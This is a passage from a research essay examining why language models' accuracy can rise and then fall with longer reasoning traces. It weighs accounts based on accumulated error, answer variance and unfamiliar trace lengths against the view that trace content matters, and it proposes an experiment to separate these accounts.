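| Steps | Additions per step | Accuracy, 3% risk | Accuracy, no risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 9.7% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 9 | 28.5% | 30.3% |
| 3 | 6 | 31.3% | 34.3% |
| 6 | 3 | 31.4% | 37.7% |
| 9 | 2 | 29.5% | 38.7% |
| 18 | 1 | 23.0% | 39.7% |

If the model could never write the wrong sub-problem, more steps would always help. The decline therefore comes entirely from the risk of that error, which recurs at every step.

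Wu and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained small transformers on such sums and told them how many additions to do per step. On problems with 24 additions, accuracy was 96% with 5 steps, 94% with 8, 89% with 12 and 68% with 24. Accuracy fell even though the problems were the same size, and the decline isn't due to the model getting stuck, since the experimenters set the step size.

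But the errors in this model are wrong statements in the trace. Each step copies out what remains of the sum, and if it drops a number, later steps work from the wrong sum. Chance determines which traces contain such a mistake, but the mistake affects the answer through the content of the trace. The model's explanation of inverse scaling therefore fits the content account at least as well as the added-computation account.

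Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, object that Wu and colleagues rely on specific assumptions about how error grows with difficulty. They instead treat each step as a choice among several options, and argue that the error in such a choice grows as a power of the number of options. If n equal choices lead to one of K possible answers, each has K^(1/n) options, and the total error is proportional to

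n × K^(2/(dn)),

where d is the number of dimensions the model needs to represent its input. Setting the derivative to zero gives a minimum at n = (2/d) ln K. With a million possible answers and d = 4, the best number of choices is about 7. The total error is about 50 times as large with a single choice, and about 1.5 times as large with 20.

Nadgir and colleagues also used different prompts to vary how long two language models reasoned about mathematics problems. Error was mostly lowest at intermediate lengths, though they say this does not prove that an optimal length exists. For the competition problems, they chose the grouping by difficulty that gave the clearest signal, which weakens that part of the evidence.

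### Attention capacity as the source of error

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, locate the source of error in attention. They argue that a model finds it harder to read its current state from the text as the chain grows, so the risk of a mistake rises with every step. For GPT-4o, they estimate the risk at step i as

0.02 + 0.001 × i,

which is 3% at step 10 and 5% at step 30. The chance of a faultless chain drops to 50% after about 22 steps, compared with 34 steps if the risk stayed at 2%. Their main task is to rearrange a row of 8 to 16 items by swapping neighbours. GPT-4o solved 78% of the puzzles that needed 10 swaps and 34% of those that needed 30.

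Guo and colleagues tested this account against a rival based on how models prefer to reason, which they associate with Wu and colleagues. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 solutions of the ideal length, expecting accuracy to rise by at least 5 points if the rival was right and by less than 3 if attention was the limit. It rose by 0.9 points. However, Guo and colleagues derived the rival's predictions themselves, and Wu and colleagues had not predicted a gain of any particular size from such training. The test also used only one small model, which may have needed more training data. And when Guo and colleagues told twelve models how many swaps each puzzle needed, accuracy rose by 5.7 points on average, which meets their 5-point threshold for the rival account.

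They have better evidence that the error rate changes with depth. A statistical test on 5,000 GPT-4o results rejected a constant rate. But self-conditioning would also make the rate rise, and they found that a mistake at one step made a mistake at the next more likely. Attention became more spread out as chains grew, but by their calculation this accounts for only about 11% of the rise in the error rate. They attribute the rest to weaker attention to the relevant tokens, but did not measure this effect separately.

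The bigger problem for the argument from falling accuracy is that "depth" here means how many swaps a puzzle needs. Guo and colleagues say that extended reasoning causes the failures, but their curve compares easy puzzles with hard ones. When they encouraged models to reason longer on the same puzzles, accuracy rose by 0.6 to 1.2 points.

### Adding "Wait" again and again

In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) lengthened reasoning on the same questions. They tested three DeepSeek models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of mathematics problems. Like Zhou, Ling and colleagues, they added the word "Wait" whenever a model would have stopped reasoning.

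On school mathematics, the smallest model scored 82.2% with its usual 385 tokens. Its accuracy rose to 87.3% at about 1,100 tokens and then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000. Accuracy rose and then fell for all three models on all three sets of problems. Ghosal and colleagues also split 16,000 tokens among several independent traces and took the most common answer. This raised the smallest model's accuracy 10.1 points above its usual score, whereas a single trace of 16,000 tokens lowered it by almost 12.

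Their explanation is that longer reasoning makes a model's answers more variable. They illustrate it with answers that lie along a line. The model's answers follow a bell curve with variance σ_π², and the reward for an answer follows another bell curve with variance σ_r². The centres of the two curves are a distance Δ apart. If S = σ_π² + σ_r², the average reward is

R = (1/√(2πS)) × exp(−Δ²/(2S)).

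To find the peak, take the logarithm and differentiate with respect to S:

d(ln R)/dS = −1/(2S) + Δ²/(2S²) = (Δ² − S)/(2S²).

This is positive when S is below Δ² and negative when S is above it, so the reward peaks where

σ_π² + σ_r² = Δ².

For example, if Δ = 3 and σ_r² = 1, the reward is 0.030 when the variance of the answers is 1, 0.081 when it is 8, and 0.059 when it is 35. Spreading the answers out at first makes more of them land near the target, but with further spread most of them land too far away on either side. If Δ² is smaller than σ_r², the model is already close to the target and any extra spread lowers the reward.

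The calculation shows that performance can rise and then fall even if the average answer never gets closer to the truth. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that the early gains from longer reasoning are largely an illusion. But they assume, without testing it, that the centre of the model's answers does not move. School mathematics problems are also marked with no credit for near misses. If the answer is 18, a model that usually outputs 40 gains little by spreading its answers over dozens of other numbers, and a model that usually outputs 18 can only become less accurate. Random spread is therefore unlikely to explain a five-point gain, and a simpler explanation is that the model corrected some of its mistakes.

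Their evidence for growing variability is a rise in entropy, which is zero when a model always gives the same answer and increases as its answers spread out. To measure it, they sampled several answers from the trace so far after each "Wait". On MATH-500, entropy rose from 0.02 to 0.12 while accuracy improved by 1.5 points. Entropy then reached 3.0 at about 16,000 tokens, where accuracy was 78.3%, compared with 83.2% for ordinary reasoning.

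An entropy of 3.0 is hard to reconcile with 78.3% accuracy. Even if the unit is bits, the 21.7% of answers that are wrong would have to include about 1,300 different values per question. The measure therefore probably also counts differences in wording, and the true spread of answers may have grown much less.

The rise may also occur only when a model is forced to continue reasoning. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) found that a Qwen model's uncertainty fell during ordinary traces on school mathematics, whether the final answer was right or wrong. Repeated prompts to reconsider may have made the answers more variable, independently of the extra computation.

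### Scattered answers and shifted answers

Suppose a model gets a question right in 40 of 100 long attempts. If the other 60 attempts give 30 different wrong answers, the right answer is still the most common, and a majority vote recovers it. If all 60 give the same wrong answer, that answer wins the vote. Accumulated noise should scatter the wrong answers, while drift towards one misleading feature should lead many attempts to the same wrong answer. Ghosal and colleagues took votes only among their independent traces of ordinary length. A vote among many traces of 16,000 tokens would have shown whether the right answer was still the most common.

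Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the two patterns by dividing error into bias and variance. Bias is the part of the error that remains after averaging a model's answers to a question, and variance is the part due to differences between its answers. They sampled at least 30 answers per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several Qwen3 models. Then they compared the longer half of the attempts at each question with the shorter half.

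On GPQA, variance made up a much larger share of the error in the longer half of the attempts than in the shorter half, but accuracy was about the same in both. A comparison of attempts with more and fewer actions on software tasks showed a similar pattern.

A model's answers can become more variable without becoming less accurate. For example, one model might always give the same answer to a given question and be right on half of the questions. Another might be right half of the time on every question, and otherwise always pick the same wrong option for that question. Both are 50% accurate. They also have the same total error by the squared-error measure that Hägele and colleagues use in some of their tests, but variance accounts for none of the first model's error and half of the second's. Evidence that long reasoning makes answers more variable is therefore not evidence that it makes them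 worse.

In these comparisons, reasoning length varied naturally, so unusual attempts could be both longer and more variable. When Hägele and colleagues requested more reasoning on GPQA, accuracy rose, and the share of error due to variance fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If noise simply built up with every step, accuracy should have fallen and the share of error due to variance should have risen. Hägele and colleagues suggest that larger reasoning budgets help models backtrack and correct errors. Some of the measured variance came from the prompt, because they used ten different sets of worked examples for each question.

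In the study by Gema and colleagues, the errors look more systematic than random, at least in the grade task, where Opus 4's predictions increasingly relied on sleep and stress. For the counting questions, a single trace that ends in 26 does not show how often the wrong answers agree. Sampling each question many times at the smallest and largest reasoning budgets would show this.

Even then, a shift would not prove that the content of the trace was responsible. *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a simplified model in which poor training leaves a systematic error, and repeated refinement first improves the answer and then amplifies that error. The shift in that model comes from repeating a flawed calculation. Scatter would not prove that content was irrelevant, either. One attempt at the question about games might focus on the 13%, another on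 the 61% and another on the number 38, and their wrong answers would then differ because of the content of their traces.

### Random choices reach the answer through tokens

The reply from noise assumes that random errors can build up regardless of the tokens' content, but it is hard to see where such errors would come from in an ordinary language model. If the weights and the prompt are fixed and the arithmetic is deterministic, the same text always produces the same probabilities, so two attempts at a question can differ only because the system drew different tokens. (On real hardware, small rounding differences can make the arithmetic nondeterministic.) If a model writes that 7 × 8 = 54, the error happens when the system draws "54" instead of "56", and it affects later steps because later passes take "54" as input.

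We can divide the variation between attempts accordingly. Let q be the probability of a correct answer once the trace is complete, which may differ from trace to trace. If a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the variance of the result is

average of q(1 − q) + variance of q.

The average of q(1 − q) measures the variation from drawing the final answer, and the variance of q measures the variation between traces. If a trace's content had no effect, all traces of the same length would have the same q, so if q varies among them, which tokens they contain must matter.

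An experimenter can check this by keeping a trace fixed and resampling only the final answer. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time. If every trace has q = 0.6, four answers drawn from the same trace will all be wrong in 0.4^4, or 2.6%, of cases. If each trace settles the answer, so that q is 1 for 60% of traces and 0 for the rest, all four will be wrong in 40% of cases.

Liao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Fractured Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, sampled several answers from the same trace and also answers from new traces, mainly with DeepSeek-R1 models on mathematics and science questions. They describe answers from the same trace as succeeding or failing almost in unison, so sampling more of them adds little. Answers from new traces are almost independent. That is expected of separate attempts at the same question, but the agreement within a trace is informative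 because it means that most of the variation lies between traces. However, their traces differed in length, so a strict test would compare only traces with the same number of tokens.

The same beginning of a trace can also lead to different answers, depending on which tokens follow. *Beyond the Last Answer* (2025) restarted reasoning from intermediate points of a trace and collected the new answers. On two sets of competition problems, the most common new answer was often more accurate than the trace's original final answer, with gains of up to 13% and 10%.

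Noise that did not depend on content would have to take another form. Each additional token, whatever it was, could make the model less certain when it sampled its final answer. This uncertainty would appear in the average of q(1 − q), which is close to what Ghosal and colleagues measured, since they sampled several answers from the same trace. But a trace that reaches three conflicting answers after repeated prompts to reconsider would also leave a model uncertain. Replacing the text after the first answer with the same number of dots would show whether length alone makes the model less certain.

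The usual form of the reply, in which mistakes accumulate from step to step, therefore can't support the claim that the trace's content has no effect, because mistakes must appear in the trace to affect later steps. But the tokens might affect the answer through their wording rather than their meaning. Two traces might lead to different answers because one begins with "First" and the other with "Let's", and the network calculates differently after each word. To separate meaning from wording, an experimenter could reword each trace, keeping its statements and length the same, and draw the final answers again. If q stayed the same after rewording but changed when a statement was made false, meaning would be the better explanation.

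## Training for longer reasoning and the reply from unfamiliar lengths

Defenders of the added-computation account can also argue that a model learns to reason at certain lengths and may fail when an experimenter pushes it well beyond them. The fall in accuracy would then be due to the limits of its training, not the content of the trace.

If this reply is correct, accuracy should begin to fall near the length of the longest training traces. Training on longer traces should remove the fall or move it to greater lengths. Models should also do well at the lengths they produce by default, because most of their training was at those lengths.

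### Three kinds of mismatch

A long trace can differ from training in its length, in the instruction that made the model continue, and in its text.

Unfamiliar length depends only on a token's position. A model that has never processed a token at position 40,000 may handle any token there badly. The large losses that Du and colleagues and Liu saw with hidden tokens are probably an example. But high positions are often more familiar than they seem. Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *e3*, point out that developers often train models on texts of up to 128,000 tokens and later limit the models' reasoning practice to about 32,000. Such a model has been trained on plenty of text at position 40,000, but it has never practiced continuing its own solution there.

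Experimenters give the model an unfamiliar instruction when they block the token that ends a trace and put "Wait" in its place. The model has probably rarely encountered that word just as it was about to answer, let alone several times in a row.

Text such as rows of dots or another model's wrong attempt can be unfamiliar to a model because it is unlike anything the model would write. Han and colleagues raise the same problem for training. To teach models to reason briefly, they shortened the models' own traces, because short solutions from elsewhere would differ too much from what the models normally produce.

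Someone who believes that the content of reasoning tokens has no effect can appeal only to unfamiliar length, because only length is independent of what the tokens say. If "Wait" harms a model and another word in the same place does not, the choice of word matters. The same is true if text is strange because of the tokens in it. Like the other replies, this one requires giving up free disposal.

### Forcing a model to continue

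Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, introduced the "Wait" method, which lengthens a model's reasoning by blocking its end and inserting the word "Wait". They trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from a Google model, then applied the method. On AIME 2024, the model's score rose from 15 of the 30 problems to 17. The gains levelled off by the sixth insertion, and blocking the end too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

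They also compared several ways of making the model continue the first two times it would have stopped. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Continuation | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (model stops) | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| No added word | 50.0 | 90.2 | 55.1 |
| "Alternatively" | 50.0 | 92.2 | 59.6 |
| "Hmm" | 50.0 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| "Wait" | 53.3 | 93.0 | 59.6 |

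When the model's reasoning was extended with no added word, it solved 14 fewer of the 500 problems on MATH-500 and 5 fewer of the 198 on GPQA Diamond, but its score did not drop on any test when "Wait" was added. Some of these differences may be due to chance, and the continuations may not have been equally long. Still, if extra length were harmful in itself, adding "Wait" should have lowered accuracy too.

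In *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling*, Ringel, Tolochinsky and Romano (2025) replaced "Wait", the instruction to continue, with a new token and used reinforcement learning to train only the vector that represents it. They froze all the other weights, so the models' general ability to handle long text could not change. The study used the same three DeepSeek models whose accuracy rose and then fell when Ghosal and colleagues kept adding "Wait".

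The 8-billion-parameter model scored 78.4% on school mathematics without intervention. When it was forced to continue up to three times, it scored 84.9% with "Wait" and 93.8% with the learned token. On MATH-500, the figures were 79.6%, 86.0% and 90.0%. On AIME 2025, the learned token did not clearly improve any of the three models' scores. An unfamiliar instruction therefore seems to limit models' accuracy on some problems. But Ringel and colleagues allowed at most 9,216 reasoning tokens, so they did not test whether a better instruction would prevent the losses that Ghosal and colleagues found at about 16,000.

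Their results also point to formatting as a cause of falling scores. Adding "Wait" made the smallest model slightly better at finding answers but worse at presenting them in the required format. Its score on school mathematics fell from 66.0% to 62.9% when a program accepted only answers in that format, but rose from 78.1% to 80.1% when a language model also judged the answers that did not fit it.

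### Practising requested lengths

An instruction to reason for longer stops being unfamiliar once a model has practised following it. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, ended each training question with a request to think for a certain number of tokens, chosen at random between 100 and 4,000. Their model had 1.5 billion parameters and had already trained on long reasoning. Its reward was

(1 if the answer is correct, 0 if not) − 0.0003 × |requested length − actual length|.

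The reward fell by 0.3 if the model missed the requested length by 1,000 tokens, and by as much as for a wrong answer if it missed by about 3,300. This encouraged the model to keep writing even on problems it could have finished sooner.

After this training, the model's traces on mathematics problems missed the requested length by about 3% on average. Between 512 and 3,600 tokens, each doubling of length raised accuracy by about the same amount. Accuracy also rose with length on GPQA and law school admission questions, which were not part of this training.

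Accuracy did not fall as reasoning grew longer, but it may not have fallen in the starting model either. That model had been trained with up to 24,000 tokens, well above the longest length requested. Its accuracy also rose over this range under the s1 method, although it was much lower at short lengths, where that method cuts reasoning off midway. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training another model with the same kind of reward and requested lengths of up to 16,384 tokens.

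### Reasoning beyond the practised lengths

Setlur and colleagues tested several open models on AIME 2025 with up to 32,000 tokens, about 1.5 to 2 times the models' training budgets (the longest traces allowed in training). Accuracy neither rose nor fell much between 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, but some models may have finished before reaching the limit. Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026) found in *Reasoning Cache* that practically all traces from a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters ended within 16,000 tokens, so a higher limit would have made little difference to that model.

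Setlur and colleagues then trained copies of a small model on the same easy mathematics problems with different token budgets. The copy trained at 4,000 tokens did best at that length but gained nothing between 8,000 and 32,000. The copy trained at 8,000 kept improving up to 24,000. It also did better at 16,000 than the copy trained at 16,000, which Setlur and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of training on very long traces. Training at a given length was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for doing well at that length.

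Their final method trained Qwen3-1.7B on easy problems at 8,000 tokens and then on harder ones at 16,000. The model's score on AIME 2025 rose from 35.5% to 43.8%, and it kept improving up to 32,000 tokens. It also gained more from the extra length when it continued by itself than when the experimenters inserted "Wait".

They say that whether a model can go beyond its training budget depends mainly on whether it can check its answers. If each independent attempt succeeds 20% of the time, a model that always recognises a right answer and stops there has a 67% chance of success within five attempts and 89% within ten. A model that cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, and so gives its latest attempt, stays at 20% however many attempts it makes.

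To test this, Setlur and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on two tasks. In Countdown, the model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, and checking an expression is much easier than finding one. After training with a limit of about 500 to 1,000 tokens, the model kept solving more problems when given 8 to 16 times as many. The other task was long multiplication, where the model rarely checked its work, and 16 times as many tokens raised accuracy by at most 2%. When they first fine-tuned the model on multiplication solutions with many checks, extra tokens helped there too. The model went far beyond its training lengths on both tasks, so unfamiliar length cannot easily explain why it initially benefited on one and not the other.

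Wu, Qu and colleagues avoid very long reasoning traces. Their model writes up to 16,000 tokens, summarises its work in at most 2,048, discards the original text and starts again from the question and the summary. On the November 2025 problems from HMMT, a mathematics competition, the Qwen3 model scored 39.8% with a single trace and 56.7% after 12 rounds. Training it to work from summaries raised the 12-round score to 66.3%, and the trained model reached nearly 70% with 512,000 tokens in total.

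They attribute the improvement to keeping each round at a familiar length and leaving distracting text out of the summaries. When each round instead received the full text of the previous attempt, the untrained model scored 46.7% or 50.0%, depending on the instructions. This was worse than with summaries but better than with a single trace, even though the context could now exceed the estimated training budget of 16,000 tokens.

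The content of the summaries also mattered. Summaries that gave only the previous answer kept the context shorter but did worse than summaries of two or more paragraphs. If familiar length were the only benefit, the shortest summaries should have done at least as well.

These studies show that training can let models reason for much longer before accuracy levels off. They provide less evidence about actual declines, because none of them used the counting questions or grade predictions on which Gema and colleagues found that larger reasoning budgets hurt performance. It therefore remains unclear whether training for length would eliminate those losses.

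### Declines at lengths models choose themselves

Reinforcement learning should remove some declines in accuracy as a side effect. If a model often reaches a right answer and then abandons it within its training budget, a reward for right answers favours stopping sooner or keeping the answer. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* proves that no finite average stopping time is optimal when only right answers are rewarded and length is not penalised. But this can hold only where further reasoning does not lower the chance of a right answer, since otherwise the reward would favour stopping. A decline at well-practised lengths is therefore a problem for the reply from unfamiliar lengths.

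The Claude models' loss of accuracy on counting questions with distracting mathematics may be such a case, since it also appeared when the models chose their own reasoning lengths. Lack of practice at long lengths also cannot explain why philosophical remarks did almost no harm, or why worked examples stopped the Claude models' decline on the grade task, unless these changes made the traces much shorter.

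But a length that a model chooses itself can still be rare in training. Han and colleagues sampled 500 answers to one problem from a DeepSeek model, and answers shorter than 1,000 tokens were extremely rare. Familiarity may also depend on the question. Opus 4 may have written 10,000 tokens many times about olympiad problems and almost never about a question like how many games someone has. Long traces on easy questions are not always unusual, though. Caldarella and colleagues found that many questions draw long traces even though several models can answer them with little or no reasoning.

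Rarity alone does not make a trace inaccurate, either. Muennighoff and colleagues resampled answers to AIME problems until every trace was below a chosen limit. With a limit of 3,500 tokens, this took an average of 655 tries per answer, yet accuracy was higher with lower limits than with higher ones. They suspect that failing attempts ran longer.

An unfamiliar problem can cause both a long trace and a wrong answer. Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, trained a small transformer on 500,000 mazes with recorded search steps, and it solved 80% of new mazes of the same kind. They then tested it on 100 grids without walls, which are trivial to solve but look unlike the training mazes. It solved only 5, and on some it kept writing until it reached its 32,000-token limit. Training failed to prepare the model for these grids, and the long traces seem to have been a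 symptom of that failure rather than the cause of the wrong answers.

Comparing models that usually write traces of different lengths gives the reply some support. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Qwen3 averaged 70 steps per trace on MATH-500, and its accuracy hardly varied with length. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 22 steps, and its accuracy fell steeply as traces got longer. A model that usually writes long traces may handle them better, but it may also be that a long trace is a sign of difficulty with the problem only in a model that usually writes short ones.

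A comparison of training budgets gives less support to the reply from unfamiliar lengths. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026), longer traces were less accurate whether models were trained with a limit of 1,024 tokens or 2,048. The correlation between length and accuracy was −0.36 with the smaller limit and −0.44 with the larger, so doubling the training budget did not weaken the pattern. Models getting stuck could explain the pattern in both cases.

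Wang and Reid compared pairs of reasoning traces that followed the same plan and found that length had a tiny effect. This does not favour either side, because the reply predicts a tiny effect at familiar lengths and the content account predicts one for traces with the same plan.

### Why a cure by training is ambiguous

If a model trained on long traces answers 2 to the question about games at every reasoning budget, the training may have got it used to long traces, or it may have taught the model to recognise that the 13% is irrelevant and to write accordingly. The fix for looped networks doesn't have this ambiguity because it involved no text.

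The training studies usually changed length and content together. Aggarwal and Welleck's model used words associated with checking and correction about twice as often in 4,096-token outputs as in 512-token outputs. The solutions that taught Setlur and colleagues' model to check its multiplication also gave it practice with longer traces. Even the learned token affects what the model writes next, although training it left all the other weights unchanged.

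When training a model to reason more briefly improves its accuracy, the cause can be equally unclear. Han and colleagues trained a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters to stop once it had enough information. On a set of olympiad problems, its output shrank by 46.3% and its accuracy rose by 4.6%. The model may have improved because it wrote less, because it left out misleading text, or because it had more practice at mathematics.

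Rewards based on length may not control length reliably. In *To Think or Not to Think*, a reward for short answers at first made Qwen3-4B's reasoning shorter without reducing accuracy. As training continued, average length grew again, mainly because wrong answers became longer.

Training with more computation can also change the method a model learns. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove this for a puzzle about cycles in *Beyond What Seems Necessary*. In a simple version with three numbers, a learner sees that 0 leads to 1 and 1 leads to 2, and has to work out where 2 leads. If it applies its rule once per answer, 2 could lead to any of the three numbers. If it has to apply the rule four times per answer, only one rule fits the same two examples, and that rule takes 2 back to 0.

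Xue and colleagues gave looped networks more loops during training and gave language models larger token budgets. Accuracy on unfamiliar problems kept improving after accuracy on familiar ones had levelled off. They attribute this to models learning a different solution. If they are right, better results after training with a larger budget do not show that the earlier errors came from unfamiliar length.

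### An experiment that could decide

Researchers could separate the two explanations by training four copies of one model on traces whose length and content vary independently. The training questions would contain distracting numbers, and every trace would end in the right answer.

| Content of the solution | Short trace (about 500 tokens) | Long trace (about 16,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem without mentioning the distractors | Copy A | Copy B |
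| Examines the distractors and explains why they are irrelevant | Copy C | Copy D |

The long traces would contain the same solutions as the short ones, with neutral text added. The two kinds of solution would have the same length, and all four copies would train on the same questions. Each question would include a length instruction, as in L1, so that every copy would be familiar with such instructions. The original model would write as much of the text as possible, to keep it close to what the copies would write themselves.

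The test would use new questions with different distractors. If the copies wrote their own traces, B might pad them with neutral text and never reason at length about a distractor. The researchers should therefore also have every copy answer from the same unfinished traces, which the original model wrote before this training. Some would be short, and others would be long and drift towards a distractor.

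If unfamiliar length caused the original decline, it should disappear only in B and D. If the content of the reasoning caused it, only C and D should improve. If both contributed, D should do best.

If B improves, its training might have accustomed it to long traces or taught it to ignore whatever comes late in them. The researchers could test which happened by putting a necessary correction near the end of a long trace. B would use the correction if it had become used to long traces, but would fail to use it if it had learned to ignore late text.
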